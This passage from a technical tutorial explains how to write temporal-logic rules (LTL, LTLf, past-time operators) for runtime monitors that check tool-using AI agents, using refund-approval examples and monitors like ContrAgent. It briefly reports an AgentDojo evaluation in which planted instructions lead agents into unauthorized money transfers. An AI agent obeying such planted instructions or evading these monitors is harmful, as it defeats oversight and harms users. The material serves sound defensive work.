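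If two formulas are insensitive, so are their negations and their conjunction. The shop can therefore enforce A and B together without testing the combination. Temporal operators do not always preserve insensitivity. For example, logged_in is insensitive because it concerns only the first step, but G logged_in is false on every padded trace.

### Where the padding misleads

The padding gives a wrong verdict when steps at which nothing is true can break a rule or rescue it. G logged_in is a rule that they break. A rescue is more dangerous, because the violation disappears. Suppose the shop requires that every open dispute eventually be closed:

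G(dispute_open → F ¬dispute_open)

This rule looks like rule B, but it requires dispute_open to become false. If an episode ends with the dispute still open, the agent has violated the rule. However, every proposition is false in the padding, including dispute_open, so the padded trace complies. Writing the rule with an event, G(dispute_open → F close_dispute), avoids the problem.

Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, study the extension that Alpern and Schneider used, which repeats the last state forever. It preserves every equivalence of ordinary LTL, and it keeps an open dispute open, so the agent's violation remains visible. But it handles events badly. If the last step of an episode is the customer's first refund, repeating that step produces endless refunds and violates rule C, which allows three. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend repetition where propositions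 describe the state of the world, and their own padding where propositions stand for actions. An agent's log usually mixes the two, so anyone using either shortcut has to check which propositions a rule contains. The translation with "alive" works for both kinds of proposition.

De Giacomo and colleagues ran their test on 18 standard Declare patterns with the model checker NuSMV and reported that all but one are insensitive. The insensitive patterns include precedence, which is the form of rule A, and response, the form of rule B. The exception, "negation chain succession", is meant to keep task b from directly following task a. Its formula contains X ¬b where it needs a weak next, so it also forbids an episode to end with task a. According to the paper, none of the informal descriptions of the pattern had mentioned this restriction. The deletion rule above has the same mistake.

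A second pattern deserves the same suspicion. "Alternate precedence" would require a fresh approval for each refund:

(¬refund W approve) ∧ G(refund → X(¬refund W approve))

The paper's table gives this pattern with a strong next and lists it as insensitive. But the formula is false on the episode "approve, refund", because the refund has no next step, and becomes true with padding, because no further refund follows. Replacing X with WX makes the episode compliant, as intended.

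### Insensitivity does not cover endless runs

The retry rule passes the insensitivity test. A padded trace contains only finitely many retries, so it satisfies the rule only if it contains none, just like the episode. Yet an endless deployment can satisfy the same formula by retrying infinitely often. De Giacomo and colleagues give a similar example. Adapted to two agents that exchange messages, it requires that at least one question occur, that a later answer follow every question, that a later question follow every answer, and that no step contain both. Some infinite traces satisfy all four conditions and no finite trace does, yet their conjunction is insensitive, because the definition compares an episode only with infinite traces on which activity stops. Insensitivity therefore justifies using LTL tools on episodes, but not copying a rule from an episode to a deployment that may never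 end.

Artale and colleagues compare finite traces with all infinite ones. They look for conditions under which formulas that are equivalent on one kind of trace are also equivalent on the other, and under which a formula satisfied by some finite trace is also satisfied by some infinite trace. The equivalence conditions matter to anyone who simplifies a rule before moving it. Replacing GF report with FG report changes nothing in an episode, but in an endless deployment the simplified rule requires a report at every step from some point on, while the original only requires that reports keep coming. In the other direction, replacing ¬X delete with X ¬delete doesn't change the rule in the deployment but does change it in an episode.

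If a formula is built from basic propositions and their negations using only "and", "or", X, F and U, an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when some finite beginning of the trace satisfies it in LTLf. This holds because each of these temporal operators requires something to happen at a definite step. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* to interpret such formulas in LTLf without changing them. By negation, a formula built the same way, but with WX, G and W in place of X, F and U, is true on an infinite trace exactly when every finite beginning satisfies it.

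Rule A belongs to the class with WX, G and W, so you can check a deployment against it by treating each beginning as an episode. Rule B belongs to neither class. If the agent always sends the receipt two steps after the refund, the deployment complies, but every beginning that stops right after a refund violates the rule. For deployments with no planned end, rules like B need a way to state conditions on infinitely many beginnings, which *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) provides.

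### How often people misread these formulas

Experienced people also make the mistakes above. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist make an error in a short introduction to LTL, which nobody in the partly expert audience noticed. The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, which the team used to build a survey. The team gave versions of the survey to 57 students in the next year's course, 29 researchers who had worked with LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud while answering.

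Respondents judged whether traces satisfied formulas, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. All traces were infinite, with a final state that repeats forever. When translating formulas into English, the 57 students got 23% of their answers wrong, the researchers 15%, and the 11 students 24%. When writing formulas, as a rule writer does, they got 47%, 28% and 47% wrong, respectively.

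The most common error in writing formulas was a missing G. For example, someone who means "whenever there is a refund, a receipt follows" writes refund → F receipt, which only covers a refund at the first step. In every round, each writing question had at least one answer that lacked a G, either in front of the whole formula or inside it. Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 people who reasoned aloud, and two of the researchers also confused "until" with "weak until".

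These rates include some answers that were correct under a different but reasonable reading of the English sentence, particularly among the 57 students. However, the researchers analysed only wrong answers in detail, and they found in spot checks that some correct formulas also reflected a misconception. For example, the F y in (x U y) ∧ F y is redundant, and the person who wrote it presumably believed that "until" does not guarantee y.

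*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) also covers finite traces, using over 3,000 answers from five surveys. Three surveys covered LTLf and its differences from LTL. Their respondents were two classes at a British university, which had had lectures on both logics, and researchers connected with a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. Students in an American course on embedded systems took the other two surveys, which covered only LTL, one before and one after a lecture on the subject.

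| Respondents | Survey | Wrong when judging traces | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | finite-trace | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | finite-trace | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers | finite-trace | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students, before the lecture | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students, after the lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

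Within each row, writing was the hardest of the three tasks and judging traces the easiest. The rows can't be used to rank the groups, because the number and difficulty of the questions varied, and the researchers answered a random selection of questions, many of them in a 15-minute slot at the conference. When asked whether equations that hold in LTL, such as ¬X a = X ¬a, also hold in LTLf, the researchers were wrong 21% of the time and the students about 7%.

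Several of the errors concerned the last step. Respondents took red ∧ ¬X blue to mean that the second state is not blue, although a trace with a single red state satisfies it. In seven answers, respondents assumed that a finite trace with a red state could satisfy G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). It can't because, as with the retry rule, every red state requires another red state two steps later. In six answers, they gave FG green as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state". That formula is correct in LTLf because of the collapse, but the right answer was that LTL cannot express the sentence, since an infinite trace has no final state.

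These results all come from small exercises with coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The respondents mostly worked without tools that show example traces, so an engineer with such tools may make fewer mistakes. Real rules are also longer and involve more propositions, which the researchers suspect would lead to further errors.

### Boundary test traces

Since people judge traces more reliably than they write formulas, a rule writer can check a formula by deciding what it should say about a few short traces and then evaluating it on them. Four traces cover the ends of an episode: a single step that contains the event, the event at the first step, the event at the last step, and no event at all. The shortest test has one step because LTLf has no empty traces. For refunds, the four traces give these results:

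| Intended rule | Formula | refund | refund, lookup, logout | login, lookup, refund | login, lookup, logout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two refunds in a row | G(refund → X ¬refund) | false | true | false | true |
| No two refunds in a row | G(refund → WX ¬refund) | true | true | true | true |
| Exactly one refund | F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund) | false | true | false | false |
| Exactly one refund | F refund ∧ G(refund → WX G ¬refund) | true | true | true | false |
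| Rule A | ¬refund W approve | false | false | false | true |
| Rule B | G(refund → F receipt) | false | false | false | true |

The upper formula is faulty for the first two rules. Its strong next operator makes it reject a refund at the last step, as in both the one-step trace and "login, lookup, refund".

The same traces catch the two errors that were common in the 2022 study. If rule B is missing its G, "login, lookup, refund" passes because the rule checks only the first step, which contains no refund. If rule A uses U instead of W, "login, lookup, logout" fails because no approval ever comes.

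Rules A and B have identical rows, so varying the refund alone cannot distinguish them. Tests of a rule about two events should also include both orders. "Approve, refund" should satisfy rule A, "refund, receipt" should satisfy rule B, and each trace reversed should violate the same rule.

Testing a rule that counts events requires a trace with one event too many. In the 2024 surveys, 14 people wrote "exactly once" as F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund) or its finite-trace counterpart. Besides the problem at the last step, this formula doesn't restrict what happens before the final refund, so it accepts "refund, refund, logout".

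## Write the rule about the past or about the future

The English version of rule A starts at a refund and refers back to an approval. The formula in the boundary tests, ¬refund W approve, starts at the beginning of the trace and refers forward. With past operators, we can write a formula closer to the English, G(refund → O approve), which means that at every step with a refund, an approval has occurred. Both formulas express rule A, but one cannot always replace the other.

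### Both forms of rules A, B and D

| Rule | With past operators | With future operators only |
|---|---|---|
| A: no refund without an earlier approval | G(refund → O approve) | ¬refund W approve |
| B: a receipt eventually follows every refund | none | G(refund → F receipt) |
| D: lookups only while logged in | G(lookup → (¬logout S login)) | (¬lookup W login) ∧ G(logout → (¬lookup W login)) |

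The two past forms start with the future operator G, but the formula inside it is pure-past, meaning that all its temporal operators look backward. Its truth at a step depends only on the trace up to that step. On a finite trace, a pure-past formula is therefore evaluated at the last step rather than the first, as in *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021).

Because O includes the present, an approval in the same step as the refund satisfies rule A. If a log can record several events in one step and the approval has to come before the refund, the rule should use Y O approve instead.

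In rule D, ¬logout S login expresses "logged in". On the example trace it is true from step 1 to step 4 and false at the logout. The future form can't refer to this state, so it has to cover the time before the first login and the time between each logout and the next login separately. If the writer forgets the first period, the rule permits lookups by an agent that has never logged in.

Past formulas are easy to write backwards. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (Fusco and Aldini, 2025) discusses a protocol in which no response may come before a request. Its future formula is correct, but the past formula beside it has the form G(request → O response), which would require a response before the first request. The restricted event belongs on the left, as in G(response → O request).

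Rule B cannot be written as G α with a pure-past α. Suppose it could, and consider an endless trace with one refund and no receipt. This trace violates rule B, so α is false at some step i. Now change the trace after step i so that a receipt comes next and there are no more refunds. The new trace complies with rule B, but α is still false at step i because nothing up to that step has changed.

A past formula can still record that a receipt is outstanding. The formula ¬receipt S (refund ∧ ¬receipt) is true exactly when some refund has had no receipt so far, as at steps 4 and 5 of the example. But requiring this formula to be false at every step would forbid any refund without a receipt in the same step.

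### Initial and global equivalence

The two forms of rule A agree at the first step of every trace, but they disagree at step 4 of the example, where the refund happens. G(refund → O approve) is true there because the approval came at step 3. ¬refund W approve is false because it depends only on step 4 onward, and the refund comes before any new approval.

Two formulas are initially equivalent if they have the same truth value at the first step of every trace, and globally equivalent if they have the same truth value at every step of every trace. Initial equivalence is enough to replace a whole rule, but not to replace part of one.

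Suppose the shop wants rule A to apply after each security alert. These two versions differ only in which form of rule A follows the arrow:

- G(alert → (¬refund W approve))
- G(alert → G(refund → O approve))

On the trace "approve, alert, refund", the first version is false because it requires a new approval after the alert, while the second is true because it accepts the earlier one. If the alert means that someone may have taken over the account, the shop presumably wants the first version.

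No future-only formula is globally equivalent to G(refund → O approve), meaning that it has the same value at every step of every trace. The traces "approve, refund" and "lookup, refund" are identical from step 2 onward, so a future-only formula has the same value at step 2 of both. But G(refund → O approve) is true at step 2 of the first trace and false at step 2 of the second.

Dov Gabbay's separation theorem describes what is missing. Every formula that mixes past and future operators is globally equivalent to a Boolean combination of formulas that each concern only earlier steps, only the present or only later steps. For rule A, the past can be split off like this:

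Y O approve ∨ (¬refund W approve)

At any step, either an approval has already come, which covers all refunds from now on, or no refund may happen until one comes. At the first step, Y O approve is false, which leaves the future form from the table. The same method works for every rule with past operators. We separate the rule, then replace each part about earlier steps with its fixed value at the first step. This gives an initially equivalent future-only rule, though it may be much longer.

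### One approval for each refund

Both forms of rule A let one approval cover any number of later refunds, because O approve stays true once it has become true. If the shop wants a new approval for each refund, the rule has to cancel an approval once the agent has used it:

G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve))

This rule requires an approval at some step before each refund, with no other refund in between. On "approve, refund, refund", the second refund fails because the first one comes between it and the approval. A refund at the first step also fails, because there is no earlier step.

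The Y is essential. Without it, the rule becomes G(refund → (¬refund S approve)), which includes the current step in the period that must have no refunds. It therefore rejects every refund except one that happens in the same step as an approval.

The future-only counterpart is the corrected "alternate precedence" pattern, (¬refund W approve) ∧ G(refund → WX(¬refund W approve)). The two formulas agree at the first step if every step has only one event. If an approval and a refund share a step, the future form accepts that approval for the refund, while the past form requires an approval at an earlier step.

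Approvals do not accumulate under either form. "Approve, approve, refund, refund" violates the rule, even though it has as many approvals as refunds. No LTL formula can require that refunds never outnumber approvals, because checking this requires an unbounded counter, and a finite-state machine can check any LTL formula.

### Safety rules as conditions on the past

Rules A and D are safety properties, and both have the form G α, where α is a pure-past formula. A property expressible in LTL is a safety property if and only if it can be written in this form. Cimatti and colleagues credit this theorem to Wolfgang Thomas (1988) and to Edward Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1992).

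Conversely, if G α is false, then α is false at some step. No continuation can change that, so the trace up to that step is a bad prefix.

For the other half, take any safety property that LTL can express. The aim is to find a pure-past α that is true at a step exactly when the trace up to that step is not a bad prefix. G α then means that the trace has no bad prefix, which for a safety property is the same as compliance. Two facts guarantee that α exists:

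- If LTL can express the property, LTLf can express the set of finite traces that are not bad prefixes.
- Whatever an LTLf formula can express at the first step of a finite trace, a pure-past formula can express at its last step, and vice versa.

The second fact goes back to the 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck. Aminof and colleagues note that this paper also introduced the hierarchy of properties in which safety is one of the lowest classes.

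Mirroring a formula does not by itself prove the second fact, because the mirrored formula applies to the reversed trace. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) describes how to reverse an LTLf formula by replacing each future operator with its past counterpart. The mirrored formula is true at the end of the reversed trace exactly when the original is true at the start of the original trace. On the same trace, the two formulas can disagree. For example, the mirror image of ¬refund W approve forbids refunds after the latest approval, so it rejects "approve, refund", which the original accepts.

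On finite traces, LTLf can express exactly the properties that first-order logic can. Swapping "earlier" and "later" in a first-order sentence reverses the property it describes, so the reversal of any LTLf property is also an LTLf property. Mirroring all the LTLf properties therefore gives the same set of properties.

Different choices of α can give the same rule when G is placed in front. For rule A, the construction yields a formula equivalent to H(refund → O approve), which stays false forever after a violation. The shorter formula refund → O approve also works, but it is false at an unapproved refund and can be true again at the next step. A program that displays only the current value of α would therefore show the violation permanently with the first formula and for a single step with the second.

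Future operators alone can also express all these safety properties. The formulas need only the temporal operators X, WX and "release", with "not" applied only to basic propositions. φ R ψ ("φ releases ψ") means that ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. Weak until can also be used, because φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ R (φ ∨ ψ). Chang, Manna and Pnueli only sketched the proof, relying on translations from two other works, and some researchers still described the question as open in 2021.

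Cimatti and colleagues gave a self-contained proof using a fragment of first-order logic that they call Safety-FO. In this fragment, "for every later moment" can range over the whole future, but "there is a moment" has to refer to a moment between two others already mentioned. Rule A fits because, for every moment with a refund, there must be a moment with an approval between the start and the refund, inclusive. Rule B does not fit because it requires a receipt at some moment after the refund, with no limit on how much later.

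On finite traces, the form G α still covers exactly the safety properties that the logic can express. The future-only class must exclude the strong next operator, X. For example, X true is false on a one-step trace but becomes true when a step is added, so the one-step trace isn't a bad prefix.

### Safety on finite traces

Fusco and Aldini derive the finite case from two operations on sets of finite traces. For a set L, ◇L contains every beginning of every trace in L, and □L contains the traces whose beginnings are all in L. A whole trace counts as one of its own beginnings. The operations are linked by a law called residuation:

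◇L ⊆ M if and only if L ⊆ □M

Both sides of the law mean that every beginning of every trace in L belongs to M. A set L of finite traces is a safety property if ◇L = L, which means that every beginning of a compliant trace also complies. Since L is always contained in ◇L and always contains □L, taking M = L in the law shows that this condition is equivalent to □L = L.

Let E be the set of finite traces at whose last step α is true. G α describes □E, the set of traces whose every prefix ends in a step where α is true. Applying □ to □E gives □E again, so □E is always a safety property. Fusco and Aldini write that, to their knowledge, researchers in temporal logic and model checking had not explicitly recognized this connection.

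The argument works only if α keeps its past operators. The paper's LTLf version puts G in front of a future formula that describes the same finite traces as α, and the equation fails for that version. For example, if α is O approve, the future formula is F approve, since both describe the traces that contain an approval. Every beginning of "approve, refund" contains an approval, but G F approve is false on this trace because no approval comes at step 2 or later. O approve and F approve agree on complete traces, but G evaluates them at every step, as in the alert example.

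### The cost in length

For rules like A and D, the two forms are similar in length. But Nicolas Markey proved in 2003 that a formula with past operators can be exponentially shorter than any initially equivalent formula with only future operators.

An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an account has n yes-or-no settings, s₁ to sₙ, and a payment lock. The shop requires that whenever all the settings have the same values as at the first step, the lock does too. O(first ∧ s₁) retrieves the initial value of s₁ from any later step, so the rule is

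G(((s₁ ↔ O(first ∧ s₁)) ∧ … ∧ (sₙ ↔ O(first ∧ sₙ))) → (lock ↔ O(first ∧ lock)))

With past operators, each additional setting adds one comparison to the formula. A future-only formula cannot refer back to the first step from a later one. The obvious solution is to write a separate case for each combination of initial values, which means 1,024 cases for ten on/off settings.

No future-only formula for this rule can avoid the growth. Let ψ be any such formula. G ψ applies the rule from every step as if that step were the first, so it requires any two steps with the same settings to have the same lock value. A machine that checks this must store a lock value for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, which takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. But an LTL formula of length m needs at most 2ᵐ states, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so the length of ψ must grow exponentially with n. The argument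 does not apply to the past form, because "first" still refers to the actual first step when a second G is added in front, and the meaning stays the same.

On finite traces, either form can be the shorter one. Translating LTLf into pure-past formulas, or the reverse, can require exponential growth, according to a 2023 paper by Artale and others that Aminof and colleagues cite. Future operators are better suited to the reverse of the settings rule, where every step has to be compared with the last one instead of the first. F(last ∧ s₁) can be used at any earlier step to check whether s₁ holds at the last one. A pure-past formula is evaluated from the last step, but once H has moved to an earlier step, no past operator can return to the last one.

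A second drawback is the size of the automaton, a finite-state machine that checks whether a trace complies. Aminof and colleagues report that a deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula can need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. For a pure-past formula, a single exponential is enough, because the automaton only has to store which parts of the formula were true at the previous step.

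### Customers, amounts and time windows

The formulas so far do not distinguish between customers, so under G(refund → O approve) an approval for one customer also permits a refund to another. Metric first-order temporal logic adds events with arguments, quantifiers over their values, and time windows measured by a clock. With c for the customer and a for the amount, rule A becomes

G ∀c ∀a (refund(c, a) → O approve(c, a))

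The approval now has to match both the customer and the amount. Rule C, at most three refunds per customer, can use nested past operators:

G ∀c (refund(c) → ¬Y O(refund(c) ∧ Y O(refund(c) ∧ Y O refund(c))))

It forbids a refund to anyone who has already received refunds at three earlier steps.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what such a refinement achieves on recorded agent runs. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Their general rule required an approval before any transfer of money. Since the recorded runs contain no approvals, it flagged every transfer. A more specific rule required only that the payee had appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data:

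G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

In banking runs by GPT-4o, the general rule flagged 79.2% of the successful attacks and 44% of the harmless runs. The payee rule flagged 70% and 24%, respectively. GPT-4o's results include only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs by many models, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general rule. It couldn't have added any, because it only flags transfers that the general rule also flags.

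The paper gives the payee formula as G ∀p (transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)). Read as a rule, this would require a transfer to every unknown payee at every step. The part in brackets describes the violation that the team's monitor, MonPoly, searches for. Anyone who copies formulas from a monitor's configuration has to check whether each one describes compliance or violation.

A window limits how far back an event counts. In another example by Kekatos and colleagues, exporting data requires consent from the past 24 hours, written O[0,24] consent. Given a log with consent at hours 0 and 50 and exports at hours 12, 48 and 60, MonPoly reported only the export at hour 48 as a violation. The team also wrote a building rule, in the same form as rule D, that permits temperature settings above 28 only while maintenance mode is on. The team made up the logs for both rules because the recorded benchmarks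 have no timestamps. The examples therefore show what the language can express, but not how well such rules perform in practice.

Windows can interact badly with Y. To require a new approval from the past 24 hours for each refund, one might write

G ∀c (refund(c) → Y(¬refund(c) S[0,24] approve(c)))

But Y moves to the previous step, and the window then counts back from there. If the approval comes at hour 0, a lookup at hour 1 and the refund at hour 40, the refund passes, because the approval was only an hour old at the lookup. Separating the conditions avoids this:

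G ∀c (refund(c) → (O[0,24] approve(c) ∧ Y(¬refund(c) S approve(c))))

If each step has only one event, the latest approval meets both conditions whenever the formula is true.

A time limit also makes a past form of rule B possible. If the receipt has to arrive within 24 hours, a missing receipt is a settled violation after that time, and the rule becomes a safety property:

G ∀c ¬(¬receipt(c) S(24,∞) (refund(c) ∧ ¬receipt(c)))

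This formula forbids any refund more than 24 hours old that still has no receipt, but it can miss a late receipt. If the receipt arrives at hour 30 and the log has no step between hours 24 and 30, the formula is never false, because the first step after the limit already contains the receipt. Regular clock entries in the log make such a miss less likely, and an entry just after each limit prevents it.

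### Choosing between the forms

For a ban with a precondition, such as rule A or D, the past form is usually better. Like the English sentence, it has the restricted action first and then what must already have happened. A program can check a proposed refund against it before the agent pays, without assuming anything about what comes later. A program can enforce the future form too, but it first has to derive from the formula that it must remember whether an approval has come. In the past form, O approve makes this explicit.

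The past form is plausibly easier to read, but this is only a judgement. The surveys by Greenman and colleagues tested future operators, so they can't show whether people make fewer mistakes with past ones.

Some bans are simpler to write with future operators because the English rule starts from a trigger. "After an alert, no refund until a new approval" is G(alert → (¬refund W approve)). The past form, G(refund → ((¬alert S approve) ∨ H ¬alert)), needs the extra clause H ¬alert to cover the case where no alert has occurred. Future operators are also necessary if the available tool accepts only future formulas, and the writer should then translate the whole rule rather than part of it.

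A requirement that something happen later, with no time limit, needs a future operator. If a rule combines such a requirement with a ban, it helps to write the two separately. The handover rule for disputed cases, ¬refund U handover, is initially equivalent to

G(refund → O handover) ∧ F handover

A monitor can use the first half of the rule to block a refund as soon as the agent proposes it, but it can't use the second half to block anything. If the episode stops before the handover, the verdict depends on whether the agent will get another session.

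## Decide what the monitor says when an episode ends

At the end of the five-step example, rule B still has an open obligation, and a monitor can't determine from the trace whether the receipt will come later. Rules A and D don't have this problem because their past forms depend only on steps the monitor has already read.

### Monitors for past operators

A monitor can check a pure-past formula without storing the trace, because the value of a past operator depends only on the current step and on values from the step before. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes a method for doing this.

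| Formula | Value at the current step | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| O p | p now, or O p at the previous step | false |
| H p | p now, and H p at the previous step | true |
| p S q | q now, or both p now and p S q at the previous step | false |
| Y p | p at the previous step | false |

The starting value stands in for the previous step when there is none. At each step, the monitor evaluates the formula from the inside out, beginning with the basic propositions. For a rule of the form G α, it evaluates α at every step and reports a violation the first time α is false. Rules A and D give these values on the example trace:

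| Step | Event | O approve | refund → O approve (rule A) | ¬logout S login | lookup → (¬logout S login) (rule D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | login | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | lookup | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | approve | true | true | true | true |
| 4 | refund | true | true | true | true |
| 5 | logout | true | true | false | true |

On "login, lookup, refund", O approve would still be false at step 3, and the monitor would report a violation of rule A there.

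The basic version of the program keeps two bits for each subformula, one for its current value and one for its previous value. Rule A's α, refund → O approve, has four subformulas (counting itself), so it needs eight bits. Havelund and Roşu point out that the program only has to keep one bit per temporal operator between steps, so rules A and D need one bit each. The time per step depends on the number of subformulas, not on the length of the trace. Rules that distinguish between customers need more memory. If each approval is valid for only one customer, the monitor needs a separate bit for every customer with an approval.

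Havelund and Roşu define "previously p" at the first step as the current value of p. They reason that monitoring can start at any moment, and that the best guess about the unseen past is that nothing changed in it. Under this convention, the rule refund → ¬Y O refund, which is meant to allow one refund, is false whenever the first step is a refund. Other tools make "previously p" false at the first step, as in the table above and in Cohen and Peled (2024), *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*. A formula with Y can therefore change meaning when someone moves it from one monitor to another.

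The second detail is that the printed program computes the rule's value at the first event but tests it only from the second event onward. The paper's example can't fail at the first event, but rule A can. On "refund, lookup, logout", the program would report nothing, because no later step contains a refund. The boundary trace with the event at the first step reveals this mistake.

A monitor can also evaluate a step before it happens. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks each tool call a language-model agent proposes, blocks the call if it would break a rule, and then removes the blocked call from the monitored trace. The removal matters when each refund needs a new approval. Suppose the agent proposes a refund above the permitted amount, and the monitor blocks it. If the blocked refund stayed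 in the trace, it would use up the approval, and the monitor would also block the corrected refund.

Rules about the result of a call are harder to enforce, because the result doesn't exist until the tool has run. ContrAgent can withhold a forbidden result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has done. A rule writer should therefore state conditions on the arguments of a call wherever possible.

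### Automata for future operators

The standard method for a formula with future operators is to compile it into a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton's current state and the next step determine its new state, and some states are accepting. For an LTLf formula, the automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far, treated as complete, satisfies the formula.

The table describes three such automata, assuming one event per step. The handover rule, which applies to disputed cases, requires a handover to a human and forbids refunds before the handover.

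| Rule | State | Accepting | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ¬refund W approve | waiting (start) | yes | to "approved" on an approval, to "broken" on a refund |
| | approved | yes | none |
| | broken | no | none |
| Handover: ¬refund U handover | waiting (start) | no | to "handed over" on a handover, to "broken" on a refund |
| | handed over | yes | none |
| | broken | no | none |
| B: G(refund → F receipt) | nothing owed (start) | yes | to "receipt owed" on a refund |
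| | receipt owed | no | to "nothing owed" on a receipt |

The automata for rule A and the handover rule have the same shape and differ only in whether the waiting state is accepting, which is the difference between W and U. Rule B's automaton is in the "receipt owed" state exactly when the past formula ¬receipt S (refund ∧ ¬receipt) is true, so one bit is enough here too.

A finite automaton can't hold an unbounded count or a running total. ContrAgent keeps such quantities in counters outside the automaton. At each step it compares a counter with its limit and passes the automaton only the result, such as whether there have been at most three refunds so far.

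Automata can be large, and ContrAgent avoids building them in full. Instead, it keeps a residual formula, which describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and rewrites it after every step. For Rule B, the residual starts as G(refund → F receipt). After a refund, it becomes F receipt ∧ G(refund → F receipt), and after the receipt it returns to the original formula. If a residual simplifies to "false", no continuation can comply.

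### Four verdicts for an unfinished trace

An automaton's state shows whether the trace would comply if it ended now. A monitor also needs to know whether later steps could change that. Researchers in runtime verification combine the two questions into four verdicts, which Xiao and colleagues adopt:

- A rule is permanently satisfied if the trace so far and all its finite continuations satisfy it.
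- It is currently satisfied if the trace so far satisfies it but some continuation does not.
- It is currently violated if the trace so far violates it but some continuation satisfies it.
- It is permanently violated if the trace so far and all its finite continuations violate it.

One can read the verdict off the automaton. An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if it leads only to accepting states, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. The same holds for non-accepting states and violations. If the example concerns a disputed case, the three rules receive these verdicts:

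| Step | Event | Rule A | Rule B | Handover rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | login | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 2 | lookup | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 3 | approve | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 4 | refund | permanently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |
| 5 | logout | permanently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |

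Rule A is permanently satisfied from step 3 because one approval covers all later refunds. Rule B is currently violated after the refund because no receipt has followed yet, though one still could. Rule B will never receive a permanent verdict. "Currently violated" therefore means that an obligation is still open. A safety property never receives this verdict because its violations are always permanent.

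The definitions cover only finite continuations, so they suit agents whose runs end. Suppose a rule says that every retry must be followed by another. After the first retry, no finite run can satisfy the rule, so it counts as "permanently violated", although an endless deployment can still satisfy it. A monitor built for episodes would therefore block the first retry in an endless deployment, even though the rule allows it.

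Residual formulas can delay a permanent verdict. Suppose a rule requires that every dispute eventually go to a human and that nothing go to a human after a security alert:

G(dispute → F handover) ∧ G(alert → G ¬handover)

After "dispute, alert", no continuation can comply. The residual contains F handover ∧ G ¬handover, which no trace satisfies, but a program that only simplifies formulas may fail to reduce it to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. ContrAgent's reports of permanent violations are correct, but they can come later than the first bad prefix.

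If the shop writes the two halves as separate rules, exact monitors for each rule will still miss the conflict. After "dispute, alert", they report the first rule as currently violated and the second as currently satisfied. ContrAgent tests in advance whether all rules in its library can be satisfied together, but this pair passes because a trace without disputes satisfies both.

### The final verdict

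When the session ends, no continuation remains, and ContrAgent replaces each provisional verdict with a final one. Its rules take the form of contracts. A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For rule A, the assumption might be that the approval service answers, and the guarantee would be rule A itself. Each contract has one of three values:

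| Value | During the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | the assumption is permanently violated | the trace violates the assumption |
| FAIL | the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not | the trace satisfies the assumption and violates the guarantee |
| ACTIVE | neither of these | the trace satisfies both |

When rule B is the guarantee and the assumption is always true, the contract is ACTIVE after the refund at step 4 and stays ACTIVE after the logout. If the session then ends, the contract's value becomes FAIL. If a receipt had come in between, it would have remained ACTIVE.

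ACTIVE covers both a rule with an open obligation and a rule that is already permanently satisfied. A display with only these three values therefore wouldn't show that the receipt is missing until it's too late to send one. The underlying four-valued verdict shows this at step 4.

The final value can also clear the agent of a violation. Suppose the assumption is F answer, meaning the approval service answers at some point. In a recorded session, the agent pays an unapproved refund while the service is silent. The value at that step is FAIL, because an answer could still come, so the assumption is only currently violated. If no answer ever comes, the final value is IDLE, which attributes the failure to the environment. An assumption about only the past, such as "the service has answered before", would settle the attribution at the step where the refund is paid.

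Xiao and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property, the final value is FAIL exactly when the value was FAIL at some step during the session. Rule B isn't a safety property, and it can fail at the end without having failed before. ContrAgent therefore checks for open obligations at the end of a session and prompts the agent to fulfil them before recording a failure. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a similar rule language for tool-using agents, but leaves "eventually" rules out of the checks during a run and scores them on the finished trace.

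### Weak, neutral and strong readings

ContrAgent's final value treats the end of the trace as the end of the agent's work. Sometimes the log merely stops. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, studied this problem for simulations of computer hardware, where a test may stop before the circuit has responded to every request. They define three readings of a rule on such a trace:

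- The weak reading accepts the trace if nothing in it counts against the rule.
- The neutral reading treats the trace as complete, as LTLf does.
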